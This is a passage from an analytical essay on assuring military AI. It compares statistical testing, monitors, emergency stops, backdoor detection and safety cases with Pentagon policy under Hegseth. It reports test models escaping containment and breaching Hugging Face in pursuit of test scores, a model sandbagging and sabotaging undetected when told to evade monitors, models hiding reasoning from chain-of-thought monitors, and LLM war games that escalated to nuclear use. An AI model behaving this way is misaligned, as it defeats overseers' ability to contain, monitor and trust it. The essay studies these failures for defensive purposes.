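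Testers who knew how often the model recognised tests could correct the calculation. If r is the share of tests it recognises, the upper bound on its failure rate in real use after n clean trials is about

3 / (n × (1 − r))

With 1,000 clean trials and r = 0.99, the bound is 30 per cent, which is nearly useless. The imagined munition requires a rate below 0.1 per cent, and to claim that, the testers would need 300,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean trials would support the claim.

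The formula also shows the value of realistic tests. If testers could reduce the share of tests the model recognises from 99 to 90 per cent, the same 1,000 trials would support a bound of 3 per cent. Without the added realism, that bound would take ten times as many trials. Armed forces have long experience of making operational tests resemble combat. But a realistic test of a language model needs authentic documents, messages and computer systems, and an army may not want to expose those to a model it doesn't yet trust.

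Measuring r is harder. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, and testers can count how often it does so. But a model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so the count could be too low and the corrected bound too reassuring.

Some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and behave differently in each, according to the press release for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Australian news agency AAP carried the release as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The release gives no rate, and the 99 per cent in the example is only an illustration.

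Tests can also miss failures because they are shorter than real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. When staff began to use it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and improved its monitoring before restoring limited use. The company attributes the problem partly to the model working for longer, which gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. If the chance of an unwanted action is 1 in 10,000 at each step, it is about 1 per cent over 100 steps but 63 per cent over 10,000. A trial of a short task is therefore weak evidence about a long one, even if the model never recognises that it is being tested.

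### When the test itself does harm

Military testing also depends on failures doing little damage. The Army can limit the damage from a faulty munition by testing it over an empty range. But in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never intended to release.

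The models were running with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full abilities. Testers learn less about a model's hacking skills if they restrict it heavily, but they take a greater risk if they don't. This dilemma has no close parallel on a missile range.

Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI said they were not acting with malicious intent. Like the imagined air force model that postponed inspections, they pursued a score by means their developers did not want. This is misalignment, but it is poor evidence that any of them had a lasting hidden aim.

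The Hugging Face case also complicates the example of the staff model, which behaved well whenever it recognised a test, because at Hugging Face the desire to pass a test led to worse behaviour. A model can therefore behave better or worse under test than in use, and testers can't assume that their results overstate the risk.

OpenAI might have prevented the Hugging Face breach by watching its test results more closely. It missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An armed force testing such models would need people with the authority to stop a test as soon as it produced an unexpected result, as a range safety officer can.

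### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested language models in military roles. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), another early study found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario, and that the scenario's wording strongly affected the models' choices.

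Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, thought such studies too simple to show how models build reputations or respond to an opponent over time. He pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of these options, without numbers ranking their severity. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and it informed only the side whose action had changed.

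| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached at least a threat of strategic nuclear attack | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column came from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions. Only Gemini started one deliberately. In 95 per cent of the games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert, which stops short of using nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

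For a military tester, the most useful result is how much GPT-5.2 changed when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. These figures correspond to one of six appearances and all eight, if the match against itself counts twice. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75 per cent when there was one. Testers who had tried only open-ended crises might have approved GPT-5.2 as a cautious adviser. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

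At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis reached the nuclear level, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. An army would naturally test a model on low-stakes work before trusting it with higher-stakes work, and here the early results would have been misleading.

These games are useful for finding behaviour that testers should investigate, but they can't provide a failure rate for real crises. Fourteen appearances per model is a small sample, and companies have since released more capable models. A nuclear strike in a game also doesn't prove that a model has the wrong aims, because Payne asked it to play a leader in a desperate situation. A model might treat the game as fiction and be more reckless than it would be in a real crisis, or treat it as a safety test and be more careful.

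### Proofs about the model's surroundings

Nobody can prove that a large model has the right aims, because nobody knows how to write those aims as a formula. But engineers can sometimes verify the small programs through which a model acts.

Suppose an army lets a model order spare parts through a program that rejects any order above $10,000, and an engineer proves that the program never passes a larger one. The proof holds whatever aims the model has learnt. But the model could place 500 orders of $9,000 each and spend $4.5 million, because the proof covers only single orders and the army cares about the total. The proof would also be of little use if the model found another way to reach the supplier, and the Hugging Face incident is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

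Formal verification works much better on the controls around a model than on the model itself. It works best when the model has few ways to act, but that restriction makes the model less useful to armed forces that want it to do more.

### Monitors and emergency stops

A runtime monitor on an experimental aircraft reads height and speed from instruments that the neural network cannot alter. A monitor for a language model has no comparable instrument for measuring intentions. Its best evidence often includes the chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model itself writes out before it answers.

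OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the model's chain of thought had become less dependable as evidence. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what appeared there, and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

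OpenAI had mostly instructed Astra to do these things, so the results show that it can do them, not that it tends to. The company's other tests suggest that the tendency had weakened. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Those two findings may not be independent. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80 cases. If the newer model also misbehaves 100 times but reveals less in its reasoning, the monitor might catch only 40. The number of flags would halve even though behaviour had not improved. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, and the improvement may well be real, but falling monitorability makes the number of flags harder to interpret.

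Future designs could make this worse. Astra uses a "looped" architecture, in which a model passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its work before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that the industry's first limit on more powerful systems should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor them, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports.

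A monitor must also act in time. OpenAI replayed records of the Hugging Face incident through an expanded monitoring system and found that it would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (Business Today, *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). The test was a favourable one, because OpenAI already knew what had happened and the recorded models could not react to the new safeguards.

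On 20 September, another model in training reached the live internet, which tested the system under less artificial conditions. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has also built an emergency stop that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The stop works through the computers that run the models, so research teams do not have to build one themselves.

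Detection, review and shutdown could thus take less than 20 minutes if the reviewer decided quickly. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that develops over a day, but much too slow for a system that controls air defences. Protection like the X-62A's has to work within a fraction of a second.

OpenAI also had a safe fallback. After the September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, which delayed its work and cost money but put nobody in danger. A commander who switched off a model during an attack might lose the radar picture his crews needed. Runtime assurance may therefore be more useful for preventing misalignment in a laboratory than in the combat systems armed forces want it for.

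### Searching for the wrong aim

Red-teaming carries over more easily because it already assumes an intelligent opponent. In the exercises that CNAS recommends, that opponent is the model itself.

AI companies now use AI to search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact other models without permission. People probably could not search as quickly or try as many combinations.

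But if the models on such a team fail to escape, the boundaries may be sound or the models may have held back. Astra can underperform without being detected, so the second explanation is possible, though there is no evidence that it has done this without instructions. An army could reduce the problem by using several models from different developers together with human experts, but it would still have to repeat the exercise whenever a more capable model arrived.

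A larger obstacle for backdoor detectors is the number of possible outputs a language model has. In a model that recognises 50 kinds of traffic sign, trigger inversion has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of labels to check. A language model builds its answers from small pieces of text, choosing each from about 100,000 options. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible answers of 100 pieces, and most of the harmful ones would look nothing like one another.

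The trigger may also be too general to find in this way. A saboteur needs a particular sign, such as a yellow square, to activate the fault, but a misaligned model might misbehave whenever it had enough access and little supervision. Countless inputs could describe that situation. Its developers would also have no clean copy to compare it with, because the same training would have produced both its useful skills and its unwanted aim.

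Methods that find a planted fault by examining a model's internal numbers are more likely to work on a misaligned model, because testers don't have to guess the trigger. Backdoor detection of this kind is close to interpretability, which has the great advantage that it can work even if the model doesn't behave badly in a test. If researchers could tell from the internal numbers that the staff model had recognised a test, they could also estimate r and correct the misleading bound.

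The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system already uses activation probes, which are usually small programs trained to distinguish patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and actions, and other AI agents can investigate the full record before deciding whether a person needs to intervene.

One probe is not enough, because even a good one can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose a model takes a million steps in a day and ten of them are part of a misaligned plan. If the probe catches 90 per cent of the bad steps and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others, it raises nine genuine alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If a reviewer model then dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps eight of the genuine ones, people have to read only 18 cases.

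This filtering works if the probe's training examples resemble the misalignment that occurs. Researchers can create examples by telling a model to deceive them, but a model that has acquired an unwanted aim on its own might have different internal patterns. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanied deception in the examples, much as the munition's network might respond to concrete pads. Interpretability is the most promising of these methods for detecting misalignment, but so far it is better for deciding where to look than for showing that a model is safe.

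### From assurance cases to safety cases

AI companies have started to write safety cases, which closely resemble military assurance cases. Safety-critical industries used safety cases first, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, extends the practice from deployment to training. The company wants structured safety documents before it continues any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. This is sensible because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that had never reached customers. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires a review before development. But its reviewers examine a planned weapon, whereas training may give a model dangerous abilities that nobody planned.

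Under the guidelines, a member of another team challenges the argument in a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. A paid sceptic with access to the evidence is a good defence against a persuasive but unsound argument. The senior reviewers, who include research and safety leaders and the chief scientist, can each veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Training must also pause automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

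OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. The corrected 3/n rule shows how a threshold could work. If testers could establish that a model recognised no more than half of its tests, 1,000 clean trials would support a bound of 0.6 per cent instead of 30 per cent. The safety case could then state this assumption, and the claim could be withdrawn if later research found a higher recognition rate.

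But a safety case cannot supply evidence that nobody has. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI's complexity makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. For a model that might conceal its aims, an honest safety case today would have to rely heavily on limiting the model's access and monitoring it closely, because testers could not show directly that the model's aims were right.

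### Which way the methods travel

AI companies could still learn from the armed forces, and the most valuable practice may be independent testing. Each US service gives operational testing to an agency separate from the office buying the weapon, while OpenAI's senior reviewers work for the company that wants to finish the model. The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation provides oversight, but outside testers with the power to delay a model would be a stronger check. Companies could also copy the military's secret test sets and designed experiments, which would make it harder to miss something as simple as the effect of a deadline.

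For large general-purpose models, however, civilian laboratories now appear to supply more of the new assurance methods than they receive from the military. These laboratories build the models, see records of the models' failures and can run experiments on their internal activity. The Pentagon's 2024 manual, which does not yet cover generative AI, contains little that resembles monitoring a chain of thought or testing whether a model can hide its abilities. Other civilian companies are contributing too, including Nvidia, which has offered an open-source platform meant to keep AI agents inside their test environments.

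This judgement is tentative because much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's descriptions of its own work, and armed forces may have classified methods. It also applies less well to weapons that use narrow neural networks, for which military trials and runtime safeguards are more developed.

The civilian methods will need adapting for military use. An army that runs a commercial model on a classified network may be unable to send the model's reasoning or internal activity to the developer, so it would need its own copies of the monitors and people who could interpret their output. NSPM-11 also complicates emergency stops, because it requires agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot disable a system that personnel depend on. A stop controlled by the developer would probably break that rule unless officials had approved it, so the government would have to operate the stop and keep somebody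 available who knew when to use it.

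## Whether the demand holds when speed is at stake

Monitors, emergency stops and long series of trials all take time and staff. The Pentagon's leaders have been trying to cut both since 2025, so the demand for dependable AI now competes with a demand for AI that can be fielded quickly.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the case for speed on 9 January 2026, when the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation. He followed them with a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In one memorandum, a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), Hegseth orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" in everything from combat to office work.

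### The argument for moving fast

Hegseth assumes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, because commercial models are improving quickly and an army with old ones will fall behind. He therefore set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and six months to deliver something to real users. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.

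He also argues that armed forces learn by using technology, so he wants operators to try AI in the field, report back within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is a serious argument, because some of the evidence an army needs can only come from use. Testers can't foresee everything an enemy will do, and the National Academies committee was certain that AI models in service would encounter situations their training had not covered.

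Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a base loses four soldiers a month to enemy drones. A new AI-guided gun would prevent three of those deaths, but it has a fault that kills one friendly soldier a month on average. If the army fields the gun at once, it saves two lives a month. If it first spends three months finding and correcting the fault, it fails to save six soldiers in that time, but then saves three a month instead of two. Testing first therefore saves more lives only if the fighting lasts more than nine months. If the crews would notice the fault in their first month and engineers could correct it straight away, the army should field the gun at once, however long the war lasts.

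The answer changes if the fault is rare and severe. Suppose the gun never hits individual soldiers, but has a 1 per cent chance each month of shooting down a transport aircraft with 300 people on board. That is also an average of three deaths a month, which cancels the gun's whole benefit. Yet the chance of a year without such an accident is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent, so the crews would probably report that the weapon was excellent. Testers, however, could test the gun against thousands of simulated transport aircraft in an afternoon.

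Learning from use therefore works well for faults that are frequent and easy to see, but badly for the kind of error that killed the Tornado's crew. It works worst for a misaligned model that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to misbehave, because its service record would be clean until then.

Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying AI. The deadline is partly reasonable, because a company has usually tested a model before releasing it, customers soon begin to find the faults it missed, and the new model may be more reliable than the old one. But using the model for tasks like writing emails will not reveal how it handles a false missile track. If installing it on classified networks takes three weeks, military testers have nine days left to check this.

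Frequent updates also make evidence from the field go out of date sooner. Suppose a supplier releases a new version every two months, and a rare fault takes six months of use to appear. By then the army is using a version three releases newer, and somebody has to check whether it still has the fault.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

The strategy's best-known claim is that the risks of not moving fast enough "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". To an AI researcher, this looks like the Pentagon admitting that it will accept misaligned AI.

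Hegseth probably did not mean that, or not only that. He never defines "alignment". The sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the Pentagon adopts new systems, and elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for agreement between policies. In the passage of his January speech that KJZZ quoted, he made the same point immediately after complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". In the military, "staffing" a paper means sending it to other offices for comment and approval. On this reading, imperfect alignment means going ahead before every office has agreed.

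The technical reading is still possible, because the memorandum is about AI models and some of its readers know the term well. Hegseth may also have intended both meanings. In either case, the sentence is too ambiguous to support a strong conclusion.

The bureaucratic reading is only slightly more comforting to somebody worried about misalignment. It would mean that Hegseth wrote a strategy that gives three million people advanced models but includes no instruction about models that pursue unintended aims. Testers also work in some of the offices whose agreement takes time. If the Army's test agency asked for two more months because a model had behaved oddly, an official following the sentence could refuse under either reading.

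### Testing as a barrier

Hegseth is much clearer about testing. Under "blockers", he lists test and evaluation alongside data sharing, security approvals, contracting and hiring as areas where the Pentagon must remove obstacles, and he tells officials to judge risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary for research and engineering is to run a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth said "we are blowing up these barriers" and that they now count as "operational risks".

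Directive 3000.09 and the 2024 manual for testing AI are Pentagon policies, not statutes. The directive's own waiver cannot remove its testing requirements, but the board's waiver power is broader on paper, and Hegseth exempted neither document from it. He may have had slow security paperwork in mind rather than weapons trials, and the board would take a considerable political risk if it waived testing for a lethal weapon. Still, an official who wants to skip a test can now ask the board for a waiver.

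The choice of under secretary is awkward too, because the same official oversees developmental testing and is one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Since August 2025 this under secretary has also been in charge of the Pentagon's chief AI office, which used to report directly to the deputy secretary, according to GAO. The under secretary is therefore responsible both for asking for more evidence and for removing causes of delay. A conscientious official could do both jobs well, but would get monthly reports only on removing delays.

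Removing barriers need not mean testing less. GAO auditors argued in a December 2025 review of weapons testing that the Pentagon could get weapons sooner by testing them better, and that testers should be "proactive" instead of reacting to finished designs, according to MeriTalk. If a tester finds in the second month that the munition's network is learning to recognise concrete pads, the programme loses a week, but it may lose a year if she finds out in the thirtieth month. Parts of Hegseth's strategy would help her, such as a project to speed up simulation. He also wants modular systems, whose parts other companies can replace without the main contractor's help, which would make it easier to swap out a faulty model.

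But the Pentagon has not been consistent about seeking feedback from operators. Hegseth wants it within days, while the Navy rejected GAO's recommendation that its test plans formally provide for continuing comments from users. The Navy said its existing policy already told programmes to work with fleet operators.

What the Pentagon measures may have a more lasting influence. The chief AI office must track how fast projects deploy, rank them by "speed and impact", and report every month. It must also measure how much people use each system and how much it affects missions, and funding will depend mainly on those figures. Hegseth does not ask for a measure of how often a system fails.

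Competition between fast and careful developers rewards the reliability that users can see. Suppose two teams build tools for planning supply convoys. One deploys after two months with a tool that makes a mistake in 4 plans out of 100. The other takes five months and reduces that to 1 in 100. The faster team's tool gets three extra months of use, but the more careful team can still win if planners notice the mistakes and change tools, which they surely would if convoys ran out of fuel. If the mistake is a route slightly more exposed than it needed to be, nobody may ever compare the two tools.

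GenAI.mil is a harder case because the 2024 manual leaves out generative AI. When Hegseth ordered these models into use at every level of classification, the Pentagon had no standard operational testing procedure for them that it could speed up or waive.

### The smaller test office

The Pentagon had already reduced its main independent check on weapons testing. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The order cut about half of its posts and almost two-thirds of the civilian ones. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that the testing office's budget would fall by 80 per cent.

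Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior defence officials agreed that the cut to the Pentagon's test enterprise could speed up delivery, but warned that the Pentagon might lose its independent oversight (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*).

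The cut weakened the office that checks whether each service's test agency has tested enough, but the agencies themselves still carry out operational testing. In 2025 the office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, for several reasons that GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee more than the largest programmes.

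The law requires the director to oversee major acquisition programmes, which are the most expensive ones. The programmes in doubt include classified projects and the "middle tier", a quick route for prototypes and for weapons that the Pentagon wants within about five years. This matters for AI because the director will oversee a new bomber whatever happens, but might not oversee a cheap autonomous drone that the Pentagon buys by the thousand, even though the drone is far more likely to choose its own targets. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command is to build weapons of that sort quickly and in large numbers.

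The office relies on a contractor's repository for its digital test data, and GAO asked whether the Pentagon needs its own. Shared data would help testers notice when the same fault appears in two systems. GAO also asked whether the office needs more secure rooms for work on classified programmes. An evaluator without a secure room cannot read the test results of a secret weapon.

### Ten projects

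GAO's survey, published in October 2026, is the best public evidence of how Pentagon teams treat their own guidance. GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal respectively with military intelligence, maps and satellite pictures, and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. The answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), except the last row, which comes from Military Times.

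| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the responsible AI tenets | Four officials said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine of the ten organisations had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
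| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
| Sharing of resources and good practice | Six said it would help them to apply the tenets |

The most worrying result is that four projects had no matching requirements. Testers check a system against its requirements, so if nobody has written down that operators must be able to switch it off, testers don't have to check that they can. The four offices that had identified no operational risks are harder to judge, because their projects may be harmless or nobody may have looked for risks.

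GAO warned that ten projects cannot represent the whole Pentagon, which had reported 378 projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the ten were also at an early stage.

GAO ran the survey between June and August 2025, months before Hegseth signed his AI strategy, although it updated its summaries of the projects until March 2026. The answers therefore show that practice was uneven before the push for speed began, but they can't show what the strategy did.

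The same is true of the Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the Pentagon are meant to solve such problems together. It stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and met again in August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI, which also contributes to dependability. That looks more like a shortage of people than hostility to the subject. Four organisations told GAO that they had difficulties during the gap that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble finding out what others did while trying to build their own system of oversight, according to Bot Mutiny.

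A 2023 memorandum gave the Responsible AI Division ten posts, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 the division had filled three, or one for every 126 known AI projects. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the chief AI office reorganised. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

Extra staff alone would not resolve two of the complaints GAO collected. The Marine Corps said the tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where some of the most consequential uses are. The Air Force said its suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data and algorithms. Evaluators cannot easily choose test cases that differ from a model's training data if they don't know what that data is.

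These gaps are odd, since the Pentagon itself promotes responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption. Officials who believed this and were in a hurry would fill the seven posts first. Leaving them empty suggests officials regard assurance as useful but treat it as something that can wait.

The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. KJZZ reported that it had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after GAO published the recommendations.

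### The quarrel with Anthropic

Hegseth's strategy also changed what the Pentagon means by "responsible AI". He presents the change as "Hard-Nosed Realism" replacing "Utopian Idealism", and asks for models without ideological "tuning" or usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

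Anthropic would not agree to this. It sold its models to the Pentagon but wanted to keep two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its argument about weapons was largely that today's models are not dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that their mistakes would harm soldiers as well as civilians. In this context, it offered to do joint research on reliability with the Pentagon, which by Anthropic's account did not accept the offer.

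The Pentagon holds that elected governments and their commanders should decide how to use lawful weapons, and that no supplier should have a veto. This is reasonable, because a company's managers do not answer to voters, may change their policy after bad press, and cannot see the intelligence on which a commander acts. If a contract clause left officers unsure whether they could use a system during a missile attack, the system would be undependable in a way that matters a great deal to them.

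The Pentagon went beyond finding another supplier and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label American law provides for products an adversary might sabotage. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, Bot Mutiny reported, a step litigants normally take after losing before a smaller panel of judges. The Pentagon told CNBC it does not comment on pending litigation. By then the Pentagon had also planned to move its classified work to other companies' models.

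Both sides claimed to want reliable weapons, and they may both have been sincere. They disagreed about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough. The Pentagon can fairly say that this is the buyer's job, but a buyer that acts as sole judge needs the means to do so. When the Pentagon claimed that role, its test office was half its former size and it had three responsible AI staff.

The designation could also affect what other suppliers are willing to admit. Suppose two companies know that their models misidentify vehicles in 2 per cent of cases. One tells the Pentagon that its model isn't ready for autonomous attack and asks to exclude that use. The other agrees to "any lawful use" and leaves the testing to the customer. If the first loses its contracts and the second gains them, other companies will conclude that admitting a weakness can lose them business. The damage is limited,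 because Hegseth's clause doesn't prevent a supplier from warning about a fault without forbidding any use. Officials could make clear that they treat warnings differently from restrictions by rewarding companies that report weaknesses, but after the dispute a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to report as few as possible.

### Wanting reliability and having to prove it

In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats reportedly struck "predictable" and "reliable" from the UN's draft text on autonomous weapons. They were refusing an obligation, not asking for unpredictable weapons. A government that wants a reliable weapon can decide for itself when the weapon is good enough, but once it accepts a duty of reliability, it may have to show its evidence to somebody else, who may not be satisfied.

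Refusing is defensible on military grounds. If the Army published results showing that its munition fails in fog, the enemy would move its launchers in fog. A treaty might also bind only the states that keep their promises, since outsiders can't tell how thoroughly a rival has tested its software. In any case, the requirement would only have been advisory, and removing it changes no American rule.

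But the argument from secrecy applies only to foreigners, since the Pentagon's own test director, GAO and congressional committees can all read classified results. The cuts to the test office are therefore harder to justify than the deletions in Geneva, and they are worse news for anyone who hopes that military demand will help AI safety. People develop test methods, record failures and produce arguments that an outsider has tried to break because they have to convince a sceptic. A commander's wish for a reliable weapon doesn't produce this knowledge by itself.

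The need for proof that AI is dependable is growing as people do less of the work. The April 2026 targeting doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates an action and a person monitors it. If an officer approves every attack and the system proposes six an hour, she has ten minutes to consider each one. If she monitors ten such systems, she has one minute, about as long as the Patriot crew had to decide about the Tornado. The Pentagon's promise of a human in the loop offers little protection if that person has no time to think. She will miss errors that she would have caught with more time, so the army has to find them in testing or accept them.

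The UN talks continue, but they work by consensus, so any large military power can again remove the same words from the document that states are now preparing.

### What keeps the demand alive

The strongest commitment on the other side is NSPM-11, which President Trump signed five months after Hegseth's strategy. A president's order outranks a secretary's. NSPM-11 requires all national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement is not a statute, but the Barrier Removal Board probably could not set it aside on its own authority. How much it requires in practice will depend on the testing methods that officials were due to deliver by October, and on whether the agencies have enough people to apply them.

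Soldiers also want dependable AI, because a bad weapon puts them at risk. Hegseth's approach gives them more influence in one respect, since a system that operators stop using will lose its funding. But they need to know what to look for. Owen Daniels of Georgetown told Military Times that troops must understand the limits of AI systems and recognise when not to hand a decision to a machine, and that the shortage of responsible AI staff could make it harder to teach them this.

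Allies have their own reasons to demand dependable AI. The two men in the Tornado were British, and any country whose aircraft fly near American weapons has an interest in how those weapons were tested. Britain applies its rules for dependable AI to suppliers through their contracts, so a company that sells the same software to Britain and the United States may have to produce evidence of dependability for Britain even if the United States does not ask for it. It would be cheaper to produce that evidence once and show it to both. However, Britain buys much less than the United States, and a company could instead give up the British market.

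Congress has the most power to sustain the demand, and some of its members want to use it. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote on 21 September 2026 that agencies appeared to have put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of "effective governance". Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, also complained at a hearing in 2025 that the Pentagon often suffers from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO reviewed responsible AI and the test office because the Senate's reports on two successive defence bills asked it to.

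Reviews do not bind the Pentagon. GAO's earlier recommendations about who should be responsible for AI and about the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, so GAO has suggested that Congress order the Pentagon to carry them out. The rules on AI and autonomous weapons that a Senate committee approved this year would also bind the Pentagon only if they became law.

How such a law was written would matter as much as what it covered. Hegseth cut the test office by removing functions that no statute required, and his board can waive only requirements that Congress did not set. If Congress required independent operational testing of every weapon that selects its own targets, regardless of its cost or how quickly the Pentagon bought it, neither Hegseth nor the board could remove that requirement. Testing would still take time, and in a war commanders would press for exceptions, but they would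 have to ask Congress for them or use one already in the law.
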